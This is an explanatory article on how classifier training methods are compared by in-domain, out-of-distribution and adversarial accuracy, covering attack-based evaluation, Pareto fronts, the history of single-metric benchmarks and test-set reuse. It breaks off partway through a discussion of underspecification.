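# Evaluating learning methods on in-domain, out-of-distribution and adversarial performance together

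## What the three measures are

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to a species or a film review to "positive" or "negative". During training, an algorithm adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its outputs match the correct labels on a large set of examples. Researchers usually judge the result by its accuracy, the share of new examples that it labels correctly. Accuracy can differ a great deal depending on whether the new examples resemble the training data, come from a different source, or have been altered to cause errors. A training method that raises accuracy in one of these cases can lower it in another, so the ranking of methods depends on which accuracy researchers use.

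Few research groups measure all three. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, observed that research covers either unfamiliar data sources or attacks, but not both. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, described three separate lines of research on language classifiers. Domain generalization deals with text from a new source. Work on dataset biases uses examples on which a shortcut from the training data fails, such as treating any sentence containing "never" as a contradiction. Adversarial robustness deals with text that someone has altered to fool the model. Each line has its own way of making test data, and the adversarial line also has its own metrics. Li, Liu and colleagues found that most testing tools cover only one kind of shift.

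### One classifier, three scores

In an invented example, ecologists train a classifier to name the animal in photographs from automatic cameras in a forest. Before training, they set aside 1,000 photographs from the same cameras, and the finished classifier names 950 correctly. They then label 1,000 photographs of the same species from cameras in a second forest, and it names 700 correctly. Last, they run an attack program on each of the original 1,000 photographs. The program tries to cause a wrong answer by changing each colour value by at most 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a change that is hard to see. The classifier names 400 of these photographs correctly despite every change the program tries.

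The classifier's in-domain accuracy is therefore 95%, its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy 70% and its adversarial accuracy 40%. Write $P$ for the distribution that produced the training data, $Q$ for a different distribution, $f$ for the classifier, $\Delta$ for the set of permitted changes, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

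$$A_{\text{ID}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)=y]$$

$$A_{\text{OOD}}(f;Q) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)=y]$$

$$A_{\text{adv}}(f;\Delta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbb{1}[f(x+\delta)=y]$$

In-domain and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy are both the share of examples a classifier gets right, measured on different data. Adversarial accuracy uses the in-domain data but counts an example as correct only if the classifier is right under every permitted change to it. All three scores are estimates of the expected accuracy over the distribution the examples came from. With 1,000 examples, the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 points either way for a score of 95%, and about 3 points for a score of 70% or 40%.

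An attack is permitted to leave an example unchanged, so any example that the classifier gets wrong unaltered also counts as a failure under attack. $A_{\text{adv}}$ therefore can never exceed accuracy on the same unaltered examples. This is guaranteed only when both accuracies are measured on the same examples. In the forest example, the classifier gets 50 photographs wrong before the attack program starts, and the program causes 550 more failures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) measures unaltered accuracy and accuracy under two attacks on the same random sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

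Gokhale and colleagues instead define adversarial accuracy at the single change that maximises the classifier's loss, the numerical penalty for a poor answer. With three or more classes, that change can leave the correct class narrowly ahead of two rivals, while a change that raises the loss less pushes one rival past it. The definition above guarantees the inequality because it requires a correct answer under all permitted changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers under attack, uses that definition.

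OOD accuracy, by contrast, can be higher than in-domain accuracy, because the examples are different and the unfamiliar ones may be easier. Gokhale and colleagues found this in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. They tested data filtering, which removes the training examples that are easy for simple classifiers, on the theory that such examples teach shortcuts. After they discarded 90% of the training data, the model scored 62.6% in-domain and averaged 65.75% over ten sets of unfamiliar examples. This is partly because filtering lowered in-domain accuracy from 89.6%. But a model trained on extra, automatically reworded examples still scored 87.2% in-domain, and it reached 92.8% on one unfamiliar set.

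### What the OOD score depends on

What counts as in-domain depends on how the data is split into training and test sets. If the ecologists shuffle all their photographs and hold out a random tenth, every camera appears in both sets and the test is in-domain. If they instead hold out all the photographs from some of the cameras, the same collection gives an OOD test. In-domain is hard to define for models trained on text or images from across the web.

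Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, made the choice explicit. They treat data as a mixture of domains, where a domain $d$ might be one hospital, camera, country or year with its own distribution $P_d$:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

The weights $q_d$ give each domain's share. In domain generalization, the test domains are absent from training, as when a tumour detector is trained on data from some hospitals and tested on data from another. In subpopulation shift, the domains are the same but their shares differ, and the usual score is accuracy on the worst domain. For instance, a model that classified land use in satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, so its score is 32.8%. This is a worst case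 over groups of examples, but it is still an OOD score because nobody alters the images.

Image corruptions such as blur, noise or fog are another common shift. RobustBench ranks models on corrupted images alongside its rankings under attack, and Croce and colleagues list corruptions among their threat models. But the corruption score belongs with OOD accuracy, because it averages over types and severities of corruption and does not involve searching for the one that would cause an error on a given image. In text, the shift is often a change of genre. Li and colleagues report that even large language models trained on ten genres generalize poorly to sentences from image captions or fiction.

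An OOD score therefore means little unless the shift is named. Koh and colleagues note that models can be robust to corruptions and still do badly on images from another dataset. They also chose the ten datasets in WILDS because accuracy dropped on them, and left out others where it did not drop appreciably, including driving scenes across locations and restaurant reviews across users and years. The gaps in WILDS are evidence that natural shifts can lower accuracy appreciably, but they don't measure how often this happens.

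OOD detection is a different task, despite its similar name. A detector classifies inputs as familiar or unfamiliar, and *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) notes that this is typically set up as a yes-or-no classification problem. Some test inputs come from classes that the model never learned. If a photograph from the second forest shows a species that isn't on the classifier's list, every answer on the list is wrong, so the photograph doesn't belong in a test of OOD accuracy. A detector can also score perfectly by flagging all 1,000 photographs from the second forest without identifying any of the animals.

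### Threat models and attacks

Adversarial accuracy depends first on the threat model, the statement of what an adversary may change, by how much, and what it knows of the model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, break it into goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any error at all, or one particular error: someone hiding malware needs the program classed as harmless and has no interest in the reverse mistake. Capabilities fix the set $\Delta$. For images the usual choice is

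$$\Delta_p = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

where the subscript $p$ selects a way of measuring size and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. With $p=\infty$ the budget caps the change to any one colour value, and with $p=2$ it caps the overall Euclidean length of the change. Knowledge runs from white-box access, meaning all the model's parameters, through access to its output probabilities, to black-box access, where the attacker sees only final answers.

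The score under attack depends heavily on the attacker's limits. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, averaged the scores of RobustBench's models on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The 98 models on the list for $p=\infty$ and a budget of 8/255 averaged 53.44% under attack, and the 20 models on the list for $p=2$ and a budget of 0.5 averaged 76.36%. The gap is not purely the effect of the threat model, because the lists contain different models, but Bunzel too regards the $p=2$ limit as the weaker threat. A budget can also be too large, because the definition assumes that no permitted change alters the true class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, noted that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey, so that no classifier could be right.

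Once the threat model is fixed, somebody still has to find the harmful change. Random sampling is a poor way to look. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion: a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching it. Attack programs search instead. A standard one, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes which small adjustment to the input would raise the loss fastest, takes a step that way, pulls the result back inside the permitted set, and repeats:

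$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $L$ is the loss and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues ran several attacks on one CIFAR-10 network, and each attack could change a colour value by at most 8 levels.

| Attack | Where the attacker computed the changes | Accuracy |
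|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on unaltered images only | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | An independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| Single gradient step | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |

The network and the permitted changes are the same in these rows, but a reader who saw only the second would think the network nearly immune. The 86.0% and 64.2% measure how the network fares against an attacker who must work from that copy. But $A_{\text{adv}}$ counts any harmful change within the limits, whether or not a given attacker can find it. This is why Carlini and colleagues, following a long-standing rule in cryptography, want the default assumption to be that the attacker knows everything about the defence.

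Any attack can miss changes that would fool the model, so a measured score is an upper bound on the true one. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) calls its own attack-based figures optimistic for this reason. Certification gives a lower bound by proving mathematically, for individual examples, that no permitted change alters the answer. Croce and colleagues say that this bound is often far too low, and they leave it out of RobustBench. If the ecologists could certify 250 photographs, the true count for their classifier would lie between 250 and 400.

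A fixed attack is one that the tester chooses in advance and runs on every model. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, each run only on the examples that the earlier ones failed to break. An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs for a particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without an adaptive attack to be of very limited use, because a defence can defeat existing attacks without removing the harmful changes. In gradient masking, the standard example, the defence distorts the gradients that PGD follows, so the search fails and the score rises, but an attacker who estimates the gradients another way still succeeds. To limit this problem, RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop inside the classifier, flags results that look unreliable, and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

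Even with a good search, the evaluator still has to choose a budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) prefer to plot accuracy against the budget $\varepsilon$, where accuracy is the share of examples whose smallest harmful change is larger than $\varepsilon$. At a budget of zero, the curve equals accuracy on unaltered inputs. For the forest classifier, it would start at 950, pass through 400 at 4 steps and keep falling. Two models' curves can cross, in which case their order depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues moved the budget away from RobustBench's setting, all ten of the ImageNet models they compared under the $p=\infty$ limit shifted by at least two places in the ranking.

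### Three things called adversarial

The small optimised changes described so far are only one kind of test called "adversarial". Language researchers often use fixed collections of edited sentences instead, with swapped letters, synonyms or added distracting phrases. *aiXamine* (2026), a test suite for language models, scores "adversarial robustness" on two such collections, AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, and scores OOD robustness separately. Other test sets consist of questions that people write to make a model fail. Li and colleagues describe projects that show crowdworkers a model's predictions, or the words that most influenced those predictions, to help them find the model's weaknesses.

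Only the optimised changes approximate a worst case, because only they involve a search against the model under test. A fixed list of edits is made without that search, so it may not lower a model's score at all. The filtered model of Gokhale and colleagues scored 62.6% on its unaltered test sentences and averaged 64.25% on versions of them produced by six kinds of automatic edit, which would be impossible if the edits were a true worst case. Questions that people write do involve a search, but against the model available to the writers at the time. When the same questions are used to test a later model, they are a fixed set of hard questions.

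*Holistic Adversarial Robustness of AI Models* (Chen, 2021) draws the line in the same place. It describes four levels of robustness, with pre-generated test sets at the lowest, under distribution shift, and optimised attacks at the levels above. Li and colleagues put all of these under one definition, since an attack also changes the distribution of inputs. That is fair, but there is still a difference in kind, because an optimised attack tailors its changes to each model, whereas an OOD test gives every model the same inputs.

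Papers on text attacks often report the attack success rate, which is the share of test examples on which the attack succeeds, or the number of tries the attack needs. Li and colleagues call ordinary accuracy meaningless for adversarial examples, except when researchers test one model on examples made to fool another. This is right for a set containing only successful attacks, where accuracy is always zero, but not for accuracy over the whole test set after an attack. In the forest example, that accuracy still counts the 400 photographs on which the attack failed. The attack success rate there is 55%, or 60% if the 50 photographs the model got wrong before the attack count as successes. Papers differ on whether to count them.

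### Training methods and Pareto dominance

All these scores describe trained models, and the same training method produces a somewhat different model when the data, network design or random starting point changes. To compare methods, researchers need to keep everything else the same, ideally over several runs, but they often can't. For example, the four main models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* were all trained against attacks with the same limits, but one had a shorter training schedule and a different optimiser, so a gap between it and the others has more than one possible cause.

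The usual baseline is standard training, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation. It picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Adversarial training replaces each loss with the largest loss that a permitted change to the input can cause. With standard training, a network that Mądry and colleagues built to read handwritten digits classified 99.2% of unaltered images correctly, but only 6.4% after an attack changed the images by a single gradient step.

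With three scores per method there may be no overall winner. One method Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of methods that no other method dominates. Suppose that method A produced the forest classifier and that two other methods, B and C, produced rivals, again with invented counts out of 1,000:

| Method | In-domain | OOD | Adversarial |
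|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 700 | 400 |
| B | 960 | 680 | 350 |
| C | 940 | 690 | 380 |

Method A dominates C, so anyone who cares only about these measures has no reason to choose C. A and B form the front. B is better in-domain, A is better on the other two measures, and the definition doesn't specify which matters more. B does not dominate C, despite its higher in-domain score, because C does better on unfamiliar and attacked photographs. However, A leads C by only one to three points on each score, which could be luck, and a careful comparison would need larger gaps or repeated runs. Adding measures also tends to enlarge the front because, barring exact ties, a new measure can add methods to it but cannot remove any.

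Gokhale and colleagues trained digit classifiers on 10,000 handwritten images and tested them OOD on three other collections. Standard training scored 98.40% in-domain and 45.96% OOD. A data-augmentation method, which adds deliberately difficult variants of the training images, scored 99.30% and 53.15%. A debiasing method, which randomises texture and colour so that the model cannot rely on them, scored 98.86% and 68.66%. Both methods dominate standard training on these two measures, but neither dominates the other. The augmentation method also did best under attack, as expected, since it trains on changes that raise the loss. It therefore beats debiasing on two of the three measures, but both stay on the front because debiasing leads by more than 15 points OOD.

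## How benchmarks came to rank by one number, and the case for it

Most benchmarks avoid ties on the Pareto front by ranking methods on one measure, usually accuracy on in-domain data. In the forest example, an in-domain ranking puts method B first but doesn't show that B comes last of the three on photographs from the second forest and under attack.

### From the data split to the published paper

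*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) divides a predictive benchmark into four parts: a prediction task, a dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Researchers tune their methods on the benchmark, put the results in a table and submit a paper. Each of these stages favors the chosen metric over others.

Benchmark organisers usually collect one body of data, split it at random and publish both parts, so the test is in-domain. They could instead hold out all the data from some cameras or hospitals, but someone would have to decide which ones. An adversarial test doesn't fit this format, because the organisers cannot publish the altered images before the model under attack exists.

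The next step is tuning. A research team trains many versions of its method with different hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of the network. It scores each version on validation data held back from the training set and keeps the best. Suppose one setting gives 95.1% on validation photographs and would give 66% in the second forest, while another gives 95.0% and would give 72%. The team keeps the first setting and never learns that the other would have scored six points higher in the second forest. Even if the team later reports OOD accuracy, it will do so for a setting it chose by validation accuracy alone.

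Tuning can also select a setting that does better than another on validation data but worse on new data, even from the same source. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no such effect in about 60% of the tuning runs it analyzed.

The paper then presents a table of methods with the best figure in bold. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research, contrasts this table with the learning curve, which was popular in the early years of machine learning. A learning curve plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so a reader can see which method needs less data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced it. Bold type also makes a tiny lead look like a clear win. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of the leaderboard for MS MARCO, a large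 dataset for search and question answering, which found no significant difference between the top three models.

A leaderboard extends the table to every published method and sorts it by one column. RobustBench, for example, sorts image classifiers by their accuracy under attack rather than their in-domain accuracy. Whichever measure the organisers choose, improving a method on another measure does not change its rank.

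Benchmark rankings also affect which papers get published. Koch and Peterson report that a state-of-the-art result, a score better than any published before, gradually replaced theoretical novelty as a necessary, but not sufficient, condition for acceptance at the main machine learning venues. Longjohn and colleagues also call such results a key factor in peer review, and *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) criticises the field for judging work by benchmark numbers or by formal guarantees in idealised settings. The team behind method A would have to explain to reviewers why A scored one point below B, and the results table would not show A's 20 extra correct answers in the second forest or its 50 extra under attack.

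### Surveys of published work

*A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) examines how often benchmarks rely on one metric. The data came from Papers with Code, an open database in which annotators recorded results from papers. The sample contained 32,209 results on 2,298 benchmark datasets, from 3,867 papers published between 2000 and 2020. The annotators used 812 names for metrics, which Blagec and colleagues reduced to 187 distinct metrics.

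The database listed a single metric for 77.2% of the datasets, two for 14.4% and three for 6%. The share with a single metric falls to 70.4% if variants of the same metric count separately. Accuracy was the most common metric, used on 38% of the datasets, and it was the only metric for 83.1% of those. Blagec and colleagues think accuracy is a poor choice where classes are unequal in size. If 95% of the examples belong to one class, a classifier that always predicts that class is 95% accurate.

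These figures count formulas and give little information about the kinds of test data used. A benchmark that lists accuracy and two other metrics for the same in-domain test set counts as having three metrics, though none measures OOD performance. Conversely, a method with an accuracy score on photographs from each forest would appear in the database as one metric on two datasets. The study shows that public rankings mostly compare methods by one formula, but it does not measure how often researchers test on unfamiliar data.

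For *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022), Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues read 200 papers from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021: 100 from ACL (language), 75 from CVPR (computer vision) and 25 from MICCAI (medical imaging). Of the 200 papers, 195 evaluated a model.

| Papers that reported | ACL (97) | CVPR (73) | MICCAI (25) | All (195) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results on in-domain test data | 78 | 72 | 25 | 175 |
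| Results on other test data | 28 | 21 | 4 | 53 |
| Statistical significance | 24 | 0 | 7 | 31 |
| Error bars or similar | 10 | 6 | 10 | 26 |

Of the papers Hutchinson and colleagues reviewed, about 90% (175) tested in-domain and about 27% (53) tested on something else, so at least 33 did both. The 53 is probably a generous count of out-of-distribution tests, because some of the language papers in that group tested whether a model could predict the properties of words in a hand-compiled list. Hutchinson and colleagues did not count adversarial tests separately. None of the 73 computer vision papers from CVPR reported whether its improvements were statistically significant, so readers often could not tell whether a lead in the results table was real or due to chance.

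Hutchinson and colleagues also set out what an evaluator must assume to treat in-domain accuracy as a sign that a model suits a particular use. There are six assumptions:

- Only the consequences of using the model matter.
- Inputs, predictions and correct labels capture everything relevant about the setting.
- The evaluator can ignore the inputs once the model has made its predictions.
- Benefits and harms fit on one numerical scale.
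- All errors are equally bad.
- The test data resemble the data that the model will meet.

OOD tests drop the last assumption but usually keep the others. A car's vision system could score well in a new city even if most of the pedestrians it misses are crossing the road, where a miss is worse than on the pavement. Adding OOD accuracy to a table therefore closes one of the gaps Hutchinson and colleagues describe but leaves most of the others.

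Gokhale and colleagues observed, without giving a count, that papers that go beyond in-domain accuracy tend to add either OOD or adversarial accuracy, but not both. If they are right, in-domain accuracy is the only score the OOD and adversarial literatures share, and a reader can't get all three scores by combining tables from two papers unless both report the same method trained on the same data.

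In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed five doctoral students, one master's student and two postdoctoral researchers about leaderboards for large language models. They report that all eight distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. Seven knew that companies can tune a model to a fixed benchmark. The three who worked on language said that reviewers expect a comparison with the highest-scoring models, whereas those in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy felt no such pressure. The systems and privacy researchers also wanted benchmarks of adversarial robustness, which the leaderboards lacked.

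The study's eight participants were recruited through one university department and by referral, so they can't show how common these attitudes are, and the study doesn't claim that they can. The main finding is also less clear than it sounds, because five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study and can hardly have relied on them much. By the study's own count, only six participants showed this mix of distrust and use. The pressure from reviewers matches what Koch and Peterson found in a much larger set of interviews, but only three people reported it here.

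### The common task method

Koch and Peterson trace the practice to speech recognition research in the United States in the 1980s. They interviewed 45 people, including the officials who introduced it, and used archives and a database of 90,000 papers. Until then, the main funder of AI research, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), had given large grants to a few prominent researchers with almost no conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to one history that Koch and Peterson quote, the managers looked for signs of nervousness in the speaker and watched how other grant holders reacted. Rival schools of AI research demonstrated their programs on toy problems and had no agreed way to decide which approach was better.

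Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had likened its appeal to funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a contest that would immediately show the agency what its money had bought. Every team would build a system for the same task. DARPA would then test the systems on recordings no team had heard and count the words each transcribed correctly. The winner would get the grant, and all teams would have to share their methods. DARPA named this the Common Task Framework.

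The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. A team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on hand-written rules, and BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from recorded examples which sounds and words are likely to follow one another. The statistical model unexpectedly won by a narrow margin. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical model beat the rule-based system decisively. Linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped build this one.

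The score was crude, since it ignored how common a word was, what it meant and how much it mattered to the sentence. Even so, it settled a question that years of debate had left open. Contests then spread to other language tasks and to computer vision. Language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remember benchmarks taking hold in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Before that, everyone at a conference had known everyone else, and some interviewees saw benchmarks as a way to track progress once the field had grown too large for that.

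### The argument for a single measure

The speech contests illustrate the first argument for using one number, which is that it settles disputes easily. A single score gives a winner or a tie between any two methods, while three scores often give neither. If the three measures were statistically independent, one method would beat the other on all of them only a quarter of the time (one chance in eight for each method), leaving three-quarters of comparisons without a winner. The measures are probably related, so the share without a winner is likely to be smaller, but a funder with one grant to award still needs a rule for those cases.

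A second premise is that one agreed number is hard to dispute. The organisers fix the test set and the metric before anyone competes, so nobody can pick the measure on which their method looks best. With three measures and no rule for combining them, the team behind B can stress in-domain accuracy, the team behind A can stress results from the second forest, and both can claim to have won. An agreed number also protects unfashionable methods. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, carried a stigma. He says that striking results on a benchmark everyone understood started to change minds.

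There is also a case for making in-domain accuracy that one number, because it needs only a random split of the data and so leaves less to disagree about. An OOD score depends on which unfamiliar data the evaluator picks, and an adversarial score depends on the threat model and the strength of the attack. Hutchinson and colleagues accept that in-domain accuracy makes sense for comparing learning algorithms, but they object to using it to decide whether a model is fit for a particular use.

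The most ambitious defence is the statistician David Donoho's *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), which attributes the speed of recent progress in machine learning to three practices that researchers now combine: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun, and competing in public challenges. Donoho calls this combination frictionless reproducibility. He defines a challenge as having a shared dataset, a set metric, competitors and a public leaderboard. A researcher can download a rival's whole experiment, run it within minutes, change one part and see whether the score improves. If it does, others can copy the change just as quickly. Without an agreed metric, they would first have to work out which of the many published changes were improvements.

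Donoho supports this by comparing fields, and says progress seems notably slower where only one or two of the three practices have taken hold. But fields also differ in other ways, including funding, and he describes industry's investment in deep learning as enormous. His argument supports having a shared number but gives no particular reason to prefer the in-domain one, since a contest scored on photographs from a second forest would also meet all his conditions.

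### Gains and costs in deep learning

Koch and Peterson think the single measure helped the field a great deal because it let researchers work together without first agreeing on a theory of intelligence, showed newcomers what counted as a contribution, and quickly showed everyone whether a new idea worked. Their main example is the 2012 ImageNet contest, where a neural network named AlexNet beat every other entry by more than ten percentage points. Its design was nearly identical to that of a 1989 network, but its makers had found a way to train a much larger version on graphics cards. The lack of a new theory didn't count against AlexNet because the contest ranked entries by accuracy.

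Koch and Peterson argue that ranking by benchmark scores made AI research less varied. They searched papers published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords on five approaches to AI, and estimated how fast papers on each approach appeared. Output on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while output on the other approaches stagnated and became a smaller share of a growing field. Some of those other approaches were easier to interpret or needed less data and computing power. Koch and Peterson argue that when publication depends on a record score, the safest plan for a researcher is to make a small change to the method that holds the current record.

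Ranking by a single measure can't be the whole explanation, though. By their own account, accuracy already dominated evaluation in the 1990s and 2000s, when several families of methods flourished. Reviewers and theorists still valued other qualities, and no family could pull far ahead on accuracy with the computers of the time. The field narrowed after large datasets, graphics cards and corporate money gave one family a lasting lead. Their evidence also concerns qualities such as interpretability and efficiency, and they did not measure whether ranking by accuracy had held back out-of-distribution or adversarial performance.

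One of Donoho's claims complicates his own case for ranking by one number. He argues that other designs, easier to explain and far cheaper to run, could have matched AlexNet's result in 2012, and that if one of them had entered and won, investment might have gone to it instead. If so, the contest correctly identified the most accurate entry, but the technology the field then adopted depended partly on who had entered.

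### Reused test sets

The last premise is that a benchmark's ranking of methods usually holds on other data. A long-standing worry is that reusing a test set makes the ranking unreliable even for new data from the same source, where the premise is weakest. In textbook statistics, researchers must leave the test set unused until the end, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and tested against them for years. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes of benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did."

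The danger lies in looking at the scores between attempts. If researchers fix $t$ models in advance and then score them all on $N$ test examples, a standard bound says that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every score lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2t/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the model's true accuracy. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model and only 2.3 points for a thousand. The bound fails if researchers design each model after seeing how the earlier ones scored. Imagine a contest with two classes and 10,000 test examples. An entrant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses and notes each score. She reverses every set that scored below 50%, then combines them all by majority vote. The result scores about 60% on that test set and 50% on any new data, because it has learned nothing except which guesses happened to match.

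In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) looked for overfitting to public test sets in over one hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. Entrants can submit repeatedly during a contest and see their place in a public ranking each time. The final ranking uses a separate test set that the organisers score only once. If entrants had fitted their models to the public test set, their scores would drop on the final one and the order would change. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting".

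Researchers have offered several explanations. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites work showing that having many classes limits the gain from reusing a test set, because random guesses are then correct less often. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang consider how much information it takes to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has seen nothing that could have leaked from the test set. If a short description is enough, the model can't have absorbed much from the test answers. The entrant with 1,000 sets of random guesses would need a very long description, because she would have to list which sets she reversed.

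The Kaggle result is strong evidence on this narrow point because it covers many contests, kinds of data and types of model. It may carry over imperfectly to academic benchmarks. Kaggle entrants know that a hidden test set will decide the final ranking, which gives them a reason to avoid overfitting to the public one, whereas academic researchers often face no second test. However, *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) notes that image classifiers kept nearly the same order on newly collected ImageNet data, which offers some reassurance about academic benchmarks.

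The two Kaggle test sets, however, came from the same distribution, so their agreement means that an in-domain ranking is a reliable guide to in-domain performance, even after heavy reuse of the test set. For the forest classifiers, such agreement would be a reason to expect B to stay ahead on new photographs from the same cameras, but not in the second forest or under attack, where B comes last in the invented counts.

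## The case for reporting all three

Some researchers accept that in-domain rankings are reliable for in-domain data and still want papers to report OOD and adversarial accuracy beside them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- Users need a classifier to work on familiar inputs, on inputs from new sources and on inputs that someone has manipulated.
- Methods with equal scores on one measure can differ on another.
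- A change that raises one measure can lower another.
- Researchers should therefore judge a method on more than the measure its designers set out to improve.

Gokhale and colleagues end their study, a comparison of five training approaches, with this recommendation.

### What users need

*Generalist++* (2025), which proposes a form of adversarial training, starts from the claim that deployed models inevitably meet both attacks and unforeseen distribution shifts. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, similarly says that a language model's output should stay correct when someone manipulates the prompt and when the input is unlike the training data.

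This claim is too strong for any single user. Ecologists may well move their cameras to a second forest, but nobody has much to gain by altering their photographs. A bank's fraud filter has adversaries from the first day. The claim is more convincing for training methods than for individual models, because a researcher who publishes a method doesn't know who will use it. Some users will have new data sources and need the out-of-distribution score, while others will have attackers and need the adversarial score.

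### Equal scores, different models

The main evidence that in-domain ties hide differences comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about the same error on held-out in-domain data. Let $R_P(f)$ be the expected loss of predictor $f$ on the training distribution. For some small tolerance $\tau$, the tied predictors are

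$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{f : R_P(f) \le \min_g R_P(g) + \tau\}$$

A pipeline that checks only in-domain error cannot distinguish between the members of $\mathcal{F}^*$, so arbitrary details of training determine which one it returns. This is harmless if they all behave alike on other data, but they often don't.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simple epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long people stay infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 per day with 5 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.35 per day with 20 infectious days. In the paper's simulation, two such fits match the early data identically but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

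Researchers trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details such as the starting parameters. They then tested all 50 models on ordinary ImageNet images, on heavily corrupted versions of those images, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test images | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between the 50 models (points) |
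|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |

The models had nearly the same in-domain accuracy. Their scores on pixelated images varied more than twenty times as much, so a lucky seed might give 24% and an unlucky one 15%. In-domain accuracy did little to predict which seeds would do better. Every correlation between it and accuracy on a corruption had a 95% confidence interval that included zero, although a sample of 50 could miss a weak correlation. The spread was much smaller on ObjectNet, at about twice the in-domain spread.

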